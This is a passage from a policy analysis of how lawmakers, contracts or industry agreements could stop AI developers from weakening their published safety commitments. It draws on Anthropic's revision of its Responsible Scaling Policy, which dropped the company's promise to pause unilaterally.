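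Under a compensation rule, Anthropic could have offered its new risk reports and safety roadmap as compensation. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund reacted badly to the revision at first but came to see these additions as valuable. They suggest Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. An agency might have asked for that and for more outside review. Or the agency could reasonably have decided that no amount of reporting was worth as much as a promise to stop, in which case Anthropic could still have made the revision and lost its bond.

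A ban with exceptions would have been harder to satisfy. Anthropic's difficulty in telling when a model crosses a threshold is new information, but it is a reason to improve the tests or redefine the threshold, and not clearly a reason to drop the pause. The company also argued that no single developer could achieve the strongest security. Under the Clean Water Act's approach, it would first have had to install the best protection available, and would then have received a limit based on what that protection achieved. Its main argument was that pausing while others continued would let careless rivals take the lead, a situation that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes "has not yet arisen". A reviewer would probably have told the company to apply again if that situation arose.

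A progression rule would have changed less. In its roughly 14,000-word account of the revision, Anthropic openly announced that it was giving up its promise to pause unilaterally. But Zhu found that the account omitted 27 of the 86 significant changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The rule would therefore have revealed more about the small changes than about the large one. To judge the large one, the reviewer would have had to choose between the arguments of Anthropic and its critics, and thoughtful people disagreed about which were right.

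ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would require every covered developer's framework to include conditions for stopping development or deployment, so Anthropic could not have removed all of them. But its American rivals would have needed such conditions too, so Anthropic would have had less reason to want the change.

### Whether developers would promise less

Any rule that makes promises harder to weaken may produce more cautious promises. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, writes in his essay that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to regard later changes as dishonourable. A legal ban on such changes would presumably have made him more cautious still.

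Lawmakers can partly address this problem by requiring a minimum content, as ARI proposes, so that a company can't protect itself by promising almost nothing. They could also let developers label a new safeguard as a trial that ends on a stated date, so that a company could, for example, try a stricter test for a year without committing to it permanently. Neither measure helps much with ambitious promises about distant capabilities, because regulators don't yet know how to require them and developers can't try them out.

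Those promises may be worth having even if they are not firm. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with jailbreak defences that the company would not otherwise have achieved, because they needed help from many teams with other priorities. He thinks the prospect of embarrassment if the company fell short was enough, without an unbreakable promise. That is a good argument for a progression rule over a ban, but it depends on revision remaining embarrassing. If a company can avoid the embarrassment of missing a target by removing it first, the target loses much of its effect. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

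### Whether the careful developers would suffer most

A ban on weakening commitments would most restrict the companies that have promised most. If one developer's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and another's block 60%, the ban would stop the first from dropping to 95% but let the second stay at 60% indefinitely. It would not restrict a company that had published no framework. Investors might conclude that companies benefit from being the last to make a promise.

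A common minimum for all developers reduces the problem, but it doesn't protect promises that go beyond the minimum. Lawmakers could go further by applying the stricter rule only to promises that companies make after it takes effect. They could also reward firm promises, for example by giving preference in government contracts to developers that accept a ban on weakening their commitments. Trade negotiators do something similar when they offer lower duties in exchange for a low tariff ceiling.

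An American law could cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, but not a developer that releases its model only in other countries. This supports an exception that lets a developer relax a safeguard because of a rival's conduct, as long as someone else decides when the exception applies and the developer must restore the safeguard once the rival improves.

### Whether errors would become permanent

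Karnofsky complains more broadly that people treat every change to a safety policy as suspect. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making it hard to change all policies for any reason. A list of exceptions aims to do this. His worry is still serious, because staff who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. AI safety also changes much faster than water treatment, so a reviewer that took three years to approve a correction would keep in place safeguards that attackers had long since learned to defeat.

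A stricter rule could also make companies less honest about danger. If a certain ability in a model triggers an expensive safeguard, the developer has a reason to deny that the model has that ability. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this incentive in its own earlier policy. The incentive would be stronger if the company could no longer revise the safeguard. None of the three rules removes it unless someone outside the company tests the model.

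People competent to grant exceptions may not exist yet. In June 2026 OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors the plan depended on had mostly not been developed. ARI also thinks there is no healthy market of private reviewers, so it would have government examiners do all the work at first. Until those examiners are in place, a strict ban could do damage because nobody would be competent to grant exceptions.

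### Contract, industry agreement or statute

A developer could already adopt some of these rules by contract. It could promise customers such as banks or hospital chains a refund if it weakened listed safeguards, or place a bond with a trustee. Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over amendments to its policy.

The parties to a contract can agree to weaken it. A customer that wants a cheaper or faster model may waive its rights, and the people at risk have no say. The companies with the most influence over a developer may prefer weaker safeguards. Hermle and Leicht argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. The strength of a contract therefore depends on how independent its enforcer is, so a trustee with no stake in the developer's sales would be a better choice than a customer or investor.

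An agreement among developers could address their fear of falling behind, and one already exists. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Less than two years later, Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause, and the other signatories had no agreed procedure for objecting.

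A stronger agreement could require a company to give notice of every amendment, let an independent panel rule on it and make the company pay into a common testing fund. It would also need to forbid other members from responding by weakening their own safeguards, or it would lead to the outcome in the third row of the table above. Competition law could block such an agreement because it generally stops rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, so a government might have to approve the scheme or run it. The developers most likely to cause trouble could also decline to join.

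Only a statute can bind a developer that does not want to be bound. It can also appoint a judge, give that judge access to the company's records and make breaking a commitment worse for the company than weakening it. Anthropic accepts much of this. According to version 3.4 of its policy, the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic suggests that, in the meantime, independent bodies could enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements.

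Legislators can also weaken their own commitments, for example by passing a federal law that replaces stricter state laws with a lower national standard. ARI's blueprint guards against this with a kind of non-regression clause, under which compliance with the federal rule would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Congress could still repeal the law, and the whole scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.
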